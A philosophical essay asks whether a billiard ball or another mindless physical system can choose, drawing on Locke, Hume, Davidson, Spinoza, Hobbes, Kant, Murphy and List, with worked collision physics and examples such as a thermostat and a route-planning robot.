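# Can a Billiard Ball Choose? Agency in Physical Systems Without Minds or Preferences

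## The billiard ball as the model of something that does not choose

A billiard ball rolls because a cue has struck it, and hardly anyone would say that it chose to roll. For more than three centuries philosophers have used the ball as a clear example of motion without choice, usually in contrast to people, who seem to move because they decide to. The question is whether words such as "choose", "decide" and "will" can be true of a physical system that has no mind and no preference about what happens next. A physical system is any part of the world that someone picks out to describe, from one ball to a whole animal. The quick answer is no, but it is harder to explain why, because a billiard ball lacks many things that people have, and it isn't obvious which of them matters.

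### Locke's two balls

The English philosopher John Locke, in *Of Power*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), distinguished active power, the ability to make a change, from passive power, the ability to receive one. Fire has the active power to melt gold, and gold has the passive power of melting. He thought watching bodies was a poor way to get the idea of active power. When a cue sets a ball moving, he wrote in section 4, the motion is no action of the ball "but bare passion", with "passion" in its old sense of something undergone. If the ball then sets a second ball moving, it only passes on motion that came from the cue, and it loses as much as the second ball gains. Locke thought people have to get the idea of *beginning* a motion from themselves, by finding that they can move a resting arm simply by willing it.

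An action, in the sense of that passage, is something a thing does, as opposed to something done to it. Locke did not always use the word this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom* points out that elsewhere in the chapter he counts convulsions as actions, though a convulsion happens to a person much as a blow happens to a ball. In that looser sense any motion is an action, so the rolling ball acts too. Acting in either sense need not involve choosing. Someone who scratches an itch without noticing has done something but has probably chosen nothing. Locke also warned that grammar can mislead here. "I see the moon" has an active verb but reports only that a person has received an impression, and "The ball rolls" looks like the same sort of sentence.

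The second ball is a tennis ball, which Locke uses in section 9 to explain freedom. He says no one takes a tennis ball for a free agent, whether it is flying or lying still, because we do not suppose it to think, and consequently do not suppose it to have "any volition, or preference of motion to rest, or vice versa". (Volition is the act of willing.) Locke starts from the absence of thought, infers the absence of preference, and from that infers the absence of freedom. He assumes without argument that only a thinking thing can prefer, and much later disagreement is about whether he was entitled to assume this.

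Locke's human examples show that preference alone doesn't make anyone free. A man falls into the water when a bridge breaks under him, even though he prefers not to fall. Another man wakes in a locked room with someone he has longed to see. He stays willingly, though he could not leave. Locke adds that a man may prefer flying to walking and still never will himself to fly.

A preference over futures is a ranking of possible outcomes that helps explain what a system does. An option is a course the system could take. A system makes a choice when it settles on one of several options, though philosophers disagree about what else a choice requires. The man in the locked room has a preference but only one option, which may be why it sounds odd to say either that he chose to stay or that he didn't.

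### What Hume used the balls for

Billiard balls are better known in philosophy as an example of causation than as an example of something that does not choose. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *An Abstract of a Book lately Published* (1740), an anonymous summary of his own *Treatise of Human Nature*, asked the reader to picture one ball at rest and another rolling quickly towards it. He called the result "as perfect an instance of the relation of cause and effect" as any we know. He wanted to know what anyone observes when one thing causes another. He found only that the balls touch, that the first ball's motion comes before the second's, and that the same thing happens whenever someone repeats the trial with similar balls. Hume argued that Adam, created with full powers of reason but no experience, could not have worked out that the second ball would move.

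Hume later put the point more vividly in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*. He could conceive of "a hundred different events" following from the collision. Both balls might stop dead, or the first might come straight back or leap off to one side. We learn which to expect only from experience.

Those hundred events "could" happen in the very weak sense that an onlooker can imagine them without contradiction. That does not make them options, because an option is a course that the ball itself could take in its actual situation. Much of the later argument about choice concerns what makes this stronger "could" true.

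Hume rejected Locke's view that willing gives us the idea of power, and his argument in *Of the Idea of Necessary Connexion* bears on Locke's contrast between balls and people. A man whose arm has suddenly become paralysed may try to move it and feel just as much in command as a healthy man does, but the arm doesn't move. Hume concluded that the feeling of command was never a perception of power, and that we learn what our wills can do the same way we learn what balls can do, by seeing what follows what.

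Joshua Wood argues in *Locke, Active Power, and a Puzzle about Ascription* (2023) that Locke has a test for calling something a cause, namely that the effect regularly accompanies it, but no test for telling an active cause from a passive one. If that is right, Locke has no principled ground for giving active power to a person's will while denying it to a ball. Wood mentions two possible repairs, that Locke held that minds are active by nature or that he held that reflection shows us active power directly, but doubts that either works. The objection weakens the claim that Locke explained the difference between the will and the ball, but it gives no reason to think the ball is active.

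### One collision, worked through

It helps to see how little goes into predicting what a ball does. Take two balls of equal mass that meet head-on, one moving at 2 metres per second and the other at rest. Leave out spin and the friction of the table, and suppose that the collision is elastic, which means that no energy of motion turns into heat or sound. The textbook chapter UCF's *Elastic Collisions in One Dimension* gives the two rules needed: total momentum (mass times velocity) stays the same, and so does total kinetic energy (half the mass times the speed squared). Write v₁ and v₂ for the velocities of the first and second ball afterwards. Because the masses are equal they cancel, and the rules become:

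v₁ + v₂ = 2

v₁² + v₂² = 4

Squaring the first equation gives v₁² + 2v₁v₂ + v₂² = 4. Subtracting the second equation leaves 2v₁v₂ = 0, so one of the two balls must be at rest. If the second ball is at rest, the first is still moving at 2 metres per second, as it was before the collision. The only other solution is that the first ball stops and the second leaves at 2 metres per second.

The balls can't share the speed equally, at 1 metre per second each, because half the energy would be lost. An equal split conserves momentum, but the second equation gives 1 + 1 = 2 where it needs 4. Dr. Dave Pool Info's *What is a stop shot, and why is it so effective?*, a page for pool players, explains that passing on only part of the momentum would mean a loss of energy.

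The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens reached the same result without starting from those equations. Van Holten (2025) retraces his reasoning in *On Huygens’ derivation of the laws of elastic collisions*. Huygens published it in brief in 1669, twenty years before Locke's *Essay*. He began with a symmetrical case, in which two equal balls that meet at equal speeds bounce back at those speeds. In DBNL's *Oeuvres complètes. Tome XVI. Percussion*, an online edition of his works, he then imagines a man on a steadily moving boat who knocks two equal balls together. Suppose the boat moves at 1 metre per second in the same direction as the first ball. The man on board sees the balls meet at 1 metre per second each and bounce back symmetrically. Someone on the shore has to add the boat's velocity to each ball's, and so sees the first ball standing still after the collision and the second moving at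 2 metres per second.

The same method applies to an off-centre hit, where the masses, speeds and angle of contact fully determine the outcome. According to MIT's notes on pool, when a ball strikes an equal resting ball off-centre, the two move apart at a right angle, provided that spin is negligible. Suppose the first ball arrives at 2 metres per second, and the line joining the two centres at contact lies 60 degrees off its path. The second ball then leaves along that line at 1 metre per second, and the first leaves at about 1.73 metres per second, 30 degrees to the other side of its original path.

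*Billiards*, from the University of Sydney, describes a filmed head-on collision on a real table in which the first ball did not stop. It had been rolling and kept its spin through the impact, so friction with the table carried it on after the other ball. Hume remarked that a ball turning on its axis will not stop after the shock, while one that skims along the table may. The outcome therefore also depends on spin, friction and a little lost energy, but these are all physical facts about the balls and the table, and explaining the outcome does not require giving the ball preferences.

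People explaining determinism often picture colliding billiard balls. Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens later. A single predictable collision does not establish it, because the thesis covers the whole world, including people. Whether people could still choose in a deterministic world is a separate dispute.

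### Five things the ball lacks

A billiard ball has no source of motion of its own, as Locke points out in section 4. Once the cue has struck it, it seems to have only one possible future. It has no goal, meaning an outcome that its behaviour serves, and no representation of options, meaning something inside it that stands for the courses it might take. It also has no mind, which is Locke's point about the tennis ball.

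Since the ball lacks all five features, it cannot show which of them choice needs. Other cases can at least separate them, as Locke's account of people does with the first two. Locke says that a person begins a motion by willing it, but that the most pressing uneasiness the person feels at the time usually determines the will. He adds that people can suspend a desire while they examine it, and some readers have suspected that this requires an act of will that no earlier cause determines. Julie Walsh, in *Locke and the Power to Suspend Desire*, argues that it doesn't. On her reading, a person can start a motion even though earlier causes have settled that it will start.

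Four simple systems do the rest of the separating.

A ball rolling in a bowl is the example closest to the billiard table. Wherever it is released on the inside wall, it rolls down, climbs the far side, swings back and eventually settles at the bottom. Gravity causes this motion, and no part of the ball registers where the bottom is. Because the ball regularly ends up there, someone who had never heard of gravity might say that it was trying to get there.

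A thermostat comes closer to having a goal than the ball in the bowl does, because part of it responds to the gap between the actual temperature and the set one. In the old-fashioned kind, a strip made of two metals bends as the room cools until it closes a switch and turns on the heating, then bends back as the room warms. If someone opens a window, the heating runs for longer. But whoever turned the dial chose the setting, and the strip holds no representation of alternative actions.

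A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims by turning thin filaments, using energy from its food. It goes roughly straight for a while, tumbles, and sets off again in a more or less random direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of food is rising, so it drifts towards food. It is hard to say much about this drift without mentioning what it is good for. The bacterium therefore has its own source of motion and arguably a goal, but it has no brain, and biologists don't need to suppose that it compares routes before setting off.

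A robot that looks ahead does compare routes. When a warehouse robot stops at a junction, for example, its program might use a stored map to calculate that three routes would take 40, 55 and 70 seconds, rank them, and send the robot down the quickest. The program represents the options, and its ranking explains what the robot does. Yet if the program contains no random step, the same map and sensor readings will always produce the same route, so only one of the three futures it calculates can happen given that program and those inputs. Adding a genuinely random step would make more than one future possible, but it would not give the robot a mind.

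The robot has a preference over futures, by the plain definition of the term. Locke's reasoning about the tennis ball would rule this out only if someone showed that the robot does not think and that a ranking made without thought is not a preference.

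## The view that only a being with a mind can choose

Locke denied that a billiard ball can act or choose. His denial that it can choose is much easier to defend. Someone who thinks that only a being with a mind can choose doesn't need to deny that billiard balls act, since they might act on each other without choosing anything.

### Acting without choosing

In *Agents and their Actions*, Alvarez and Hyman (1998) hold that acid literally acts when it dissolves a lump of zinc. They define an agent as anything that exercises a power to cause an event, and the acid exercises its power to dissolve zinc. A person who drops the zinc into the acid is also an agent, but unlike the acid, a person can choose whether to exercise a power, and can choose for a reason.

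The American philosopher Richard Taylor had argued that the acid cannot be an agent, because it never makes sense to call it "up to" the acid whether it dissolves the zinc. Alvarez and Hyman reply that this doesn't follow. If it is never up to the acid, then the acid cannot choose whether to exercise its power, but it still has that power.

Hyman also argues from verbs, in *Three Fallacies about Action*, that acting doesn't require thought. "Grind" means the same thing whether a cook is grinding meat or a bird's gizzard is grinding seeds. If acting required thought, the word would have to change its meaning between the two. A few verbs, such as "murder", do imply a mind, so a shark can kill people but not murder them. One can apply the same test to "choose". A magnet passed over sand literally pulls out the iron filings, but "the magnet chose the iron filings" sounds like a figure of speech.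 So "choose" seems to imply a mind, as "murder" does. This is weak evidence, though, since people also readily say that a satnav chose the motorway.

Someone can scratch an itch without choosing to, and can also choose something without acting. A child who chooses to let a parent carry her to bed, for example, does nothing while she is carried. Hyman concludes that the distinction between active and passive is different from the distinction between voluntary and not voluntary, and that philosophers confused the two for three centuries because they thought almost exclusively about people moving their own limbs.

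In *Agency*, Weissman accepts that fire and wind act but reserves "agency" for things that also have intention and inhibition and can earn credit or blame. This choice of wording matters little, as long as nobody infers from "the acid acts" that the acid decides.

### Which ball struck which?

Locke denied that the ball acts, because it only passes on motion that it got from the cue. Hyman thinks there is no real contrast between passing motion on and producing it. When a bus driver transfers children from school to a playing field, the same children get off as got on. Motion is not made up of separate items that can be tracked in this way, so there is no fact about whether the second ball has the very motion that the first one lost. Locke relied on the amounts being equal. But if an equal loss disqualifies the ball, then a real action would have to add motion or energy to the world, which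 no human arm does and only a miracle could do.

When a moving billiard ball hits a resting one, the forces on the two balls are equal and opposite, as Newton's third law states. For example, suppose that ball A arrives at 2 metres per second, touches resting ball B for 0.0002 seconds and stops dead. If each ball has a mass of 0.17 kilograms, A loses 0.17 × 2 = 0.34 kilogram-metres per second of momentum, so the average force on it is 0.34 ÷ 0.0002 = 1,700 newtons. B gains the same momentum in the same time, so the average force on it is also 1,700 newtons, in the opposite direction.

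Even the question of which ball did the striking has no fixed answer. Newman (2022), in *A causal ontology of objects, causal relations, and various kinds of action*, describes one collision from three frames of reference. A frame of reference is a standpoint for measuring positions and speeds, and these three differ only in moving steadily relative to one another. With the speeds used here, and with motion towards the right counted as positive, the collision looks like this:

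| Observer | Before (A, B) | After (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Standing by the table | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Moving right at 2 metres per second | 0, −2 | −2, 0 |
| Moving right at 1 metre per second | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

The observer by the table sees A strike B. The observer who keeps pace with A sees B come in from the right and strike A, which was at rest. The third observer, like Huygens's man on the boat, sees them strike each other. The laws of mechanics hold equally for all three. Newman infers that the basic causal relation in a collision is two objects acting on each other, and that it is a mistake to look for one event (A's striking) that produces another (B's moving off).

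This is a problem for Locke's description, because the direction of the "transfer" also reverses. An observer at the table sees A give its motion to B, while an observer moving alongside A sees B give its motion to A. All observers agree only that the collision changed each ball's velocity by 2 metres per second, in opposite directions. They also agree that the cue had changed A's velocity and not B's, which may be part of why A looks like the one that did something, but that happened before the collision. People do tend to ascribe unequal forces to colliding objects, and Waldmann and a colleague proposed a model in which this habit comes from a pre-Newtonian idea of an "impetus" that a moving thing carries and hands over.

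Philosophers disagree about whether physical interactions allow a distinction between agent and patient (the thing acted on). Ingthorsson (2024), in *Causal Efficacy*, thinks that one-way influence is incompatible with the physics, because whenever one thing influences another, the other exerts the same kind of influence back, at the same time and to the same degree. Oderberg (2025), in *Action, passion, power*, replies that a collision contains two actions, A's on B and B's on A, and that neither could happen without the other, much as a triangle cannot have sides without angles. Oderberg defends the medieval principle that an agent, insofar as it is acting, does not change. On this view, whatever happens to A in the collision happens because B is acting on it.

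Oderberg also offers a test for telling agent from patient. One thing acts on another if the first persists while the second comes into existence or ceases to exist, or if the second changes intrinsically while the first does not. When wood dents metal and the metal chips the wood, the test must be applied to each change separately. The same is true of billiard balls, since each slightly squashes the other before both spring back. Kuykendall (2024), in *In Defense of the Agent and Patient Distinction*, looks instead at the result of the interaction. An enzyme that breaks up another molecule keeps its own kind and structure, so the enzyme is the agent. Two ideal billiard balls both stay intact, so this condition doesn't pick out either as the agent. Kuykendall presents it only as one sufficient condition for the distinction, so failing to meet it doesn't show that the balls are not agents.

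On any of these accounts, if A acts on B, then B acts on A. Locke was probably wrong to call the ball purely passive, but his mistake doesn't weaken the view that only a being with a mind can choose. If acting in this sense were enough for choosing, a ball at rest on the table would have chosen as much as the ball that hit it.

### What a mind is supposed to add

Aristotle's account of choice in the *Nicomachean Ethics* is still the model for many later ones. He defines a choice as a desire, shaped by deliberation, for something in our own power. A doctor, for example, takes healing as the end and deliberates only about the means, working back to something that can be done now. The desire to heal then becomes a desire to take that step. A person can wish never to die but cannot choose it, because there is no means of achieving it. Choice is also rather rare on this account. Aristotle says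 that children and animals act voluntarily but do not choose, and that the same is true of an adult who acts on the spur of the moment.

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought that only a being with a will could have active power. "Power to produce any effect implies power not to produce it", he wrote in his *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788), in a line that Alvarez and Hyman quote. He thought that without a will, nothing could settle whether a being produces the effect or not. This looks false as a claim about every power to cause change, because acid dissolves zinc on contact and has no power not to, but it is much more plausible as a claim about choosing. Alvarez, who calls acid an agent, later described the power to act intentionally as a two-way power, a power either to do something or not to do it.

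Most recent work starts from the American philosopher Donald Davidson, whose papers of the 1960s and 1970s led to what philosophers now call the standard theory of action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* explains the theory with one of Davidson's examples. Someone flips a switch, turns on the light, and alerts a burglar outside. Davidson counts this as one event with three descriptions, intentional under the first two and unintentional under the third. An event is someone's action if it is intentional under at least one description, so alerting the burglar is something the person did, even without knowing the burglar was there.

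Davidson also claimed that an event is intentional only if a reason causes it, where a reason is a desire paired with a belief about how to satisfy it. Suppose Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and knows that Gus sells it. Both pairs would make sense of the trip, but Larry goes for the haircut. Davidson asked what could make this true, other than that the haircut pair causes the trip and the soda pair does not. Philosophers who deny that reasons are causes have been trying to answer this question since.

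Later versions of the theory add intentions. A person can want clean teeth, believe that this takes a visit to the dentist, and still stay at home for months before forming an intention to go. Forming an intention is close to what most people mean by deciding, but this raises a puzzle. If deciding to go is itself an action, it seems to need a prior intention to decide to go, in which case the matter was already settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes the philosopher Alfred Mele's answer, which is that the person intends beforehand only to settle whether to go. Deciding to go is then intentional, even though the person did not intend in advance to decide that way.

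A billiard ball has none of this. The player pots the red intentionally, but the ball does not roll intentionally under any description.

### "In order to"

A player might say, "I chose the corner pocket in order to leave the white near the black." This could be a lie, but everyone knows what would make it true. "The ball chose the corner pocket in order to finish the game" is not true, and no other purpose would make it true. The ball's angle, speed and spin explain why it went into the corner pocket, but none of these counted in favour of that pocket for the ball.

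I think the best argument for needing a mind is the one behind this example.

A coin can land in either of two ways, but it doesn't choose between them. To choose, a being has to settle on one course over another, so it has to believe that more than one is open to it. Only then can it have a reason to pick one of them. Believing something is a state of mind, so anything that chooses has a mind.

A shopper faced with two identical tins of soup can take the left one without a reason to prefer it. This is consistent with the argument that only a being with a mind can choose, because the shopper still has a reason to take one of the tins and believes both are available. People usually have a reason for their particular pick, but the argument does not require one.

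The argument also doesn't depend on Davidson's claim that reasons are causes. Some philosophers think that "in order to" explanations are a separate kind, made true by how the person would have behaved if things had been different. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mary eats asparagus that is both delicious and healthy. If she would still have eaten it had it been tasteless, but would have left it had it been bad for her, then she ate it for her health. The ball rolls the same way whether the corner pocket is worth ten points or none, and only changes to things like the angle or the cloth make a difference.

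The argument is weakest at its last step, which infers that a thing has a mind from the fact that it takes several courses to be open. The warehouse robot at its junction stores three routes and ranks them by time. If it takes those routes to be open, a defender of the view must either credit it with a mind or give up the view. Anyone who denies that it does must explain what the robot lacks. The argument also doesn't settle which things have minds, so a panpsychist, who believes that all matter has some form of mind, could accept every step. But without some such extra claim, the argument gives no reason to think that the ball can choose.

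### Spiders, infants and cats

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt compares two spiders. One is walking along the ground. The other's legs move in the same pattern because a boy is pulling strings tied to them. Only the first spider moves its own legs. Yet it has presumably not deliberated, and it would be a stretch to say that it has reasons.

Frankfurt explains that the walking spider guides its movements as they happen. Guidance does not require constant intervention. A driver coasting downhill may be content with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls, but is still in charge of the car because he is ready to step in. A ball rolling down the same hill might follow the same path, but nothing in it is ready to correct a swerve, so it never guides its movement, just as the spider on strings does not.

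The spider is a good objection to the view that directing one's own movements requires deliberation or reasons. It is a weaker objection to the claim that choosing requires a mind, because moving one's legs is not the same as choosing where to go, and a spider that can sense its surroundings may have a simple mind. Some philosophers think even bacteria have a minimal kind of agency that involves no mental representation. If that agency included choice, it would challenge the claim more directly.

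Infants and animals are harder cases for this view, because people do say that they choose. A toddler pushes away the blue cup and reaches for the red one, and a cat gives up on one mouse hole and settles down beside another. Davidson argued that acting for a reason requires beliefs, and that only a creature with the concept of belief can have beliefs, which rules out animals. Since he also defined action in terms of intentional action, he seems committed to saying that a cat stalking a bird is not acting at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this sort of scepticism about animals "moribund".

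One way to resist this view is to lower the requirements for agency. Helen Steward argues that our basic idea of an agent needs only simpler attitudes directed at objects, such as a cat's towards a bird. Another is to keep the requirements high and say that some animals meet them. Kaufmann has argued that chimpanzees plan in a fairly sophisticated way. A third objection is that human reasoning has to grow out of something, both in each child and in the history of the species, which is hard to explain if there was no agency beforehand. Adults also do many things intentionally out of habit, with no more deliberation than the cat.

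These replies imply that a simpler kind of mind is enough for choosing, but they don't challenge the claim that choosing requires a mind. The toddler still sees both cups and wants one. A defender of Aristotle can still say that the toddler doesn't choose, but "choice" there translates *prohairesis*, a Greek term with a narrower meaning than the English word, so this doesn't settle whether toddlers can choose in the ordinary sense.

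### The climber

The objections so far have been about whether a mind is necessary for choice. Having one is not sufficient, since a person who accidentally falls downstairs has a mind but doesn't choose to fall. Under the standard theory, which is stricter, a movement is an intentional action if the right beliefs and desires cause it. Davidson, who defended this theory, also identified a problem with it.

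A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen and the man falls. His desire and belief give him a reason to let go, and they cause his grip to loosen, but he does not choose to let go or do it intentionally.

In a milder version of the problem, someone does act, but the result comes about in the wrong way. Davidson also describes a man who shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the enemy to death. Similarly, a pool player might aim for a corner pocket and miss, but the ball comes back off three cushions and drops into the same pocket. The player chose that pocket and the ball went in, but the shot was a fluke. The climber's case is more serious because the opening of the climber's hands was not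 even an action.

One repair is to require that the intention cause the movement directly, with no attack of nerves in between. But other events, such as nerve signals, come between intention and movement in normal cases too, so this repair needs a way to tell which of them are harmless. A more promising repair is to require that the movement respond to circumstances. If the rope had been sticky, a climber letting go on purpose would have opened his hands differently, and if he had noticed a safety latch fastening the rope to his hips, he would have dealt with the latch. The unnerved climber's hands would have done the same thing regardless. This requirement is close to Frankfurt's idea of guidance, and it fits the spider as well. Davidson was pessimistic about all such repairs, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he suggested that the theory is best read as giving only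 necessary conditions.

The climber example therefore refutes the claim that mental causes are sufficient for action and choice, but it can't show that a mind is unnecessary, because the climber has one. He lacked control over his hands at that moment, just as the ball lacks control over its motion.

Some philosophers think the climber example reveals a flaw in the whole approach, which describes a series of causes and leaves out the person who acts. On the standard theory, the player's desires move the arm, the arm moves the cue, and the cue moves the ball. It isn't obvious why there should be a choice at the start of that chain and none at the end. Mele replies that the theory doesn't leave out the agent, because desires don't deliberate or decide, and the agent is simply the human being who does. This is a fair answer to the charge that the theory omits the person, but it won't satisfy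 someone who thinks that if earlier causes fix what the player wants, the player no more settles where the ball goes than the cue does.

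## The view that people and billiard balls are in the same position

Some philosophers and scientists argue that people are made of the same kinds of matter as billiard balls and obey the same laws, so if the ball doesn't choose because earlier causes fix its path, people, including the player, don't choose either. The argument is older than Locke's *Essay*, and its best-known version is about a stone.

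### The stone that thinks it is free

In a letter of 1674, the Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza defined a free thing as one that exists and acts solely by the necessity of its own nature. He held that God is free in this sense, but that external causes determine everything in the created world. His example is a stone that keeps moving after being pushed. If the stone became able to think while moving, and knew that it was trying as hard as it could to keep going, he wrote, it "would believe itself to be completely free" and would think it kept moving only because it wanted to.

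Spinoza thought people were in the same position. They know what they want, but they don't know what made them want it. A baby thinks it freely wants milk, and a drunk man thinks he is freely saying things he will later regret. Spinoza's critic had argued that a man can tell from experience that he is able to write or not to write. Spinoza replied that a man who dreams that he wants to write has no power not to dream that he wants to.

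Fifteen years later, Locke argued that a tennis ball is not free because it does not think or prefer motion to rest. Spinoza's stone thinks and prefers motion, but it still hasn't chosen to move. Being aware of moving, and even glad to be moving, is therefore not enough for choice.

Spinoza's stone is a less effective example for showing that people are in the same position. The stone would follow the same path without its thoughts, because its wish to keep moving has no effect. A thirsty woman who lost her wish for water, however, would probably stay in her chair. But Spinoza also argues that desires like the woman's thirst have causes too, and this point doesn't depend on the stone. He grants that people are sometimes unconstrained, in the sense that they are not acting against their wills, but denies that they ever act without necessity.

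### Hobbes's top and Kant's turnspit

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes had already used a similar example against John Bramhall, the Bishop of Derry. *The questions concerning liberty, necessity, and chance* (1656) describes a wooden top that boys keep spinning with a whip. It runs to one wall and then another, and sometimes hits men on the shins. If the top could feel its own motion, Hobbes wrote, it would think the motion came from its own will, unless it felt what lashed it. In a dig at Bramhall, he then asked whether a man is any wiser when he runs to one place for a benefice (a paid church post) and to another for a bargain, and "troubles the world with writing errors".

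Hobbes defined liberty as the absence of external impediments to motion, so even a ball rolling across an empty table has liberty. He thought that people are free to do what they will but not free to will. In a line that Russell quotes in *The Free Will Problem*, he accepted that "I can do if I will" but called it absurd to say "I can will if I will". Hobbes can still distinguish a man from a ball, because only the man has a will to act on, but he holds that this will is no less necessary than the ball's motion.

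Critics asked both men what would become of blame. Spinoza answered that wicked people are just as harmful and fearsome if they are wicked from necessity. Hobbes said that we do blame fire for burning cities, in the sense that we say it has done harm, but that we don't seek revenge on it because we can't make it ask forgiveness.

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant thought it made no difference whether the causes of an action lie inside the person. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he wrote that people call a projectile's flight free because nothing outside pushes it along, and a clock's motion free because it moves its own hands. In the same "comparative" sense, a man acts freely when his own ideas and desires move him. Kant called this a "wretched subterfuge". He argued that whatever a person does results from earlier states, which result from still earlier ones, and that the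 past is no longer in the person's power. If people had only this kind of freedom, it would be no better than that of a turnspit, a device that turns roasting meat by itself once wound up.

Kant thought that people have a freedom that turnspits lack. He held that natural causes determine a person's actions only as they appear in time, and that the same person is free as a "thing in itself", outside time. On his account, a theft is the necessary result of what came before it, but the thief must have been able to refrain, because under the moral law he ought not to have stolen. Kant said that complete insight into someone's mind would let us predict their conduct as certainly as an eclipse, and that we could still call them free. This view preserves the contrast with the ball, but it has a serious drawback, because no observation could show whether anyone has this freedom. Kant admitted that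 it was very hard to explain how freedom and necessity combine in a single action.

### Murphy's electrons and bats

The physicist Tom Murphy defends a modern version of the argument without Kant's way out. In *Decisions, Decisions*, a post on his blog Do the Math, he argues that either electrons and bats carry out decisions by the same rules, or neither makes "free" decisions. Which of these is true depends on how one defines a decision. An electron's path depends on the positions, velocities and spins of all the other particles, and it has no alternative. A bat is far more complicated, but Murphy thinks physics governs it just as completely.

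Murphy then describes many lifeless things as deciding. One is a Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which steel balls hang in a row. If someone pulls back and releases one ball, one flies out at the far end. If someone releases three balls out of five, three fly out, so the middle ball somehow "knows" that it may carry on. Murphy explains that the balls must conserve both energy and momentum and so "have no other choice".

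The conservation of momentum and kinetic energy nearly determines what the balls in a Newton's cradle do. If two balls of mass 1 arrive together at speed 1, their momentum is 2 and their kinetic energy is ½ + ½ = 1. A single ball can't leave at speed 2, because it would have the right momentum but a kinetic energy of 2. But when one ball hits two resting balls at speed 1, the two laws would also allow it to bounce back at speed ⅓ while the other two leave together at ⅔. There is still only one possible outcome in an ideal cradle, because the balls collide in pairs, one pair after another, and in each collision the moving ball stops and the other takes over its speed.

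Murphy also compares an amoeba that changes course in response to its surroundings with a hurricane that does the same. A river "decides" to flow downhill, and it may cut a new channel through the bank if a logjam blocks it. His simplest living example is a dormant spore, with nothing going on inside it. He imagines that it "decides" to wake up when a molecule of the right shape fits a receptor on its surface, like a key that releases a coiled spring.

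Murphy still allows one difference between an ant and a rock, which is feedback. An ant's decisions affect whether it survives and reproduces, while a hurricane's turn has no effect on whether it passes anything on to later hurricanes. Do the Math's *Ditching Dualism #10* illustrates this with a mixed population of amoebas near an unfamiliar toxin. Most ignore it or move towards it and die, but a few happen to find it repellent and survive. A million years later, their descendants "want" to get away from the toxin, although no amoeba ever chose that want. Murphy thinks people are no different. As in Hobbes's point about willing to will, a person would have to want to control a want in order to control it, and that second want must also have come from somewhere.

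Murphy himself blurs the line between living and lifeless things. A long spit of sand, for instance, alters the waves and currents in ways that maintain and even extend it. His river is a weaker example, because although a blocked river may turn into a lake, this is mostly a fact about how we use the word "river". A billiard ball lacks the sand's kind of feedback. It is still a billiard ball whichever pocket it falls into, and its fall doesn't affect how later balls roll.

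Murphy stresses that none of this makes the future predictable. He estimates that the air molecules in a room collide about 10³⁶ times a second, and that after about a dozen successive collisions nobody could predict which molecules would hit which. He also allows for quantum chance, so what he calls determinism is looser than the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything. His main claim is that nothing outside physics, such as a soul, can override it. Unpredictability doesn't set people apart, because the air is unpredictable too.

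A reader objected that the laws of physics are no excuse for a man who beats his wife. Murphy replied on Do the Math that a murderer could say his atoms made him do it, but the judge and jury could say their atoms demanded a death penalty. He added that people do make choices, and that physics generates them entirely. Someone could accept this and still think a bat's decisions have little in common with an electron's motion.

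Bats and electrons obey the same laws, but only a bat can digest a moth. Someone can likewise reject the either-or between electrons and bats, and consistently say that bats decide, though not freely, and that electrons don't decide at all. They might say, for example, that deciding is a calculation that a bat's brain carries out and an electron doesn't. Murphy's argument seriously challenges one way of contrasting people with balls, on which a ball has only one possible future and a person has several. But the ball also lacks a goal and any representation of options, and the fact that people obey the laws of physics does not show that they lack these too.

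### Several options at the level of persons

The philosopher Christian List agrees that choosing requires more than one open option, but he denies that deterministic physics would leave people with only one. In *Agential possibilities* (2023), he argues that what is possible depends on the level of description, meaning how much detail a description of a system includes. A physicist could describe a customer in a café as a huge arrangement of particles. A psychologist would describe her as someone at the counter who likes both coffee and tea and is about to order. Many different arrangements of particles fit the psychologist's description.

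Take two of them, p₁ and p₂, and suppose that the laws of physics are deterministic:

p₁ leads to q₁, in which she orders coffee.

p₂ leads to q₂, in which she orders tea.

Each physical state has exactly one future, but p₁ and p₂ both amount to the same psychological state, A. At the level of persons, A can therefore lead to either coffee or tea.

An earlier paper, *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (List, 2011), gives the exact definitions. A history is a complete sequence of states over time. A level is deterministic if any two possible histories that are the same up to some moment are also the same afterwards. The two physical histories in the café are consistent with determinism because they differ from the start, but the two psychological histories are the same up to A and then diverge, so the psychological level is not deterministic. An action is possible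 for the customer if it occurs in at least one psychological history that matches hers so far. Both orders are therefore possible for her.

The logic is fine, but it is harder to say why possibility at this level should matter. List answers that our best guide to what is real in any domain is our best scientific theory of it, and that our best theories of human behaviour treat people as having options. Economists and psychologists explain what someone did partly by what else they could have done, and adding an option that nobody takes can change what their theories predict. Nobody can use particle physics to explain why a taxi driver goes to the address the passenger gave.

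List thinks this also fits how people talk. When people say "Brutus could have chosen not to murder Caesar", they normally mean that this was possible given his capacities as an agent, rather than given the full physical history of the world. List accepts that a deterministic theory of psychology would undermine his position, but he sees little reason to expect one.

*No Easy Compatibilism* (2025) objects that the customer is in only one physical state. If that state is p₁, she will order coffee, and the fact that she would have ordered tea in p₂ doesn't give her a real alternative. The paper compares this to a video game that seems to have two possible next states. Two different strings of code could each have produced the game's present state, but each string leads to only one of the next states. A player who found out which string was running would conclude that there had never been a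 real alternative. If the café is like this, List's forks show only that psychologists don't know the customer's full physical state. In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, Gebharter (2020) also uses a probabilistic model based on List's own assumptions to argue that physical determinism rules out doing otherwise at the agent's level.

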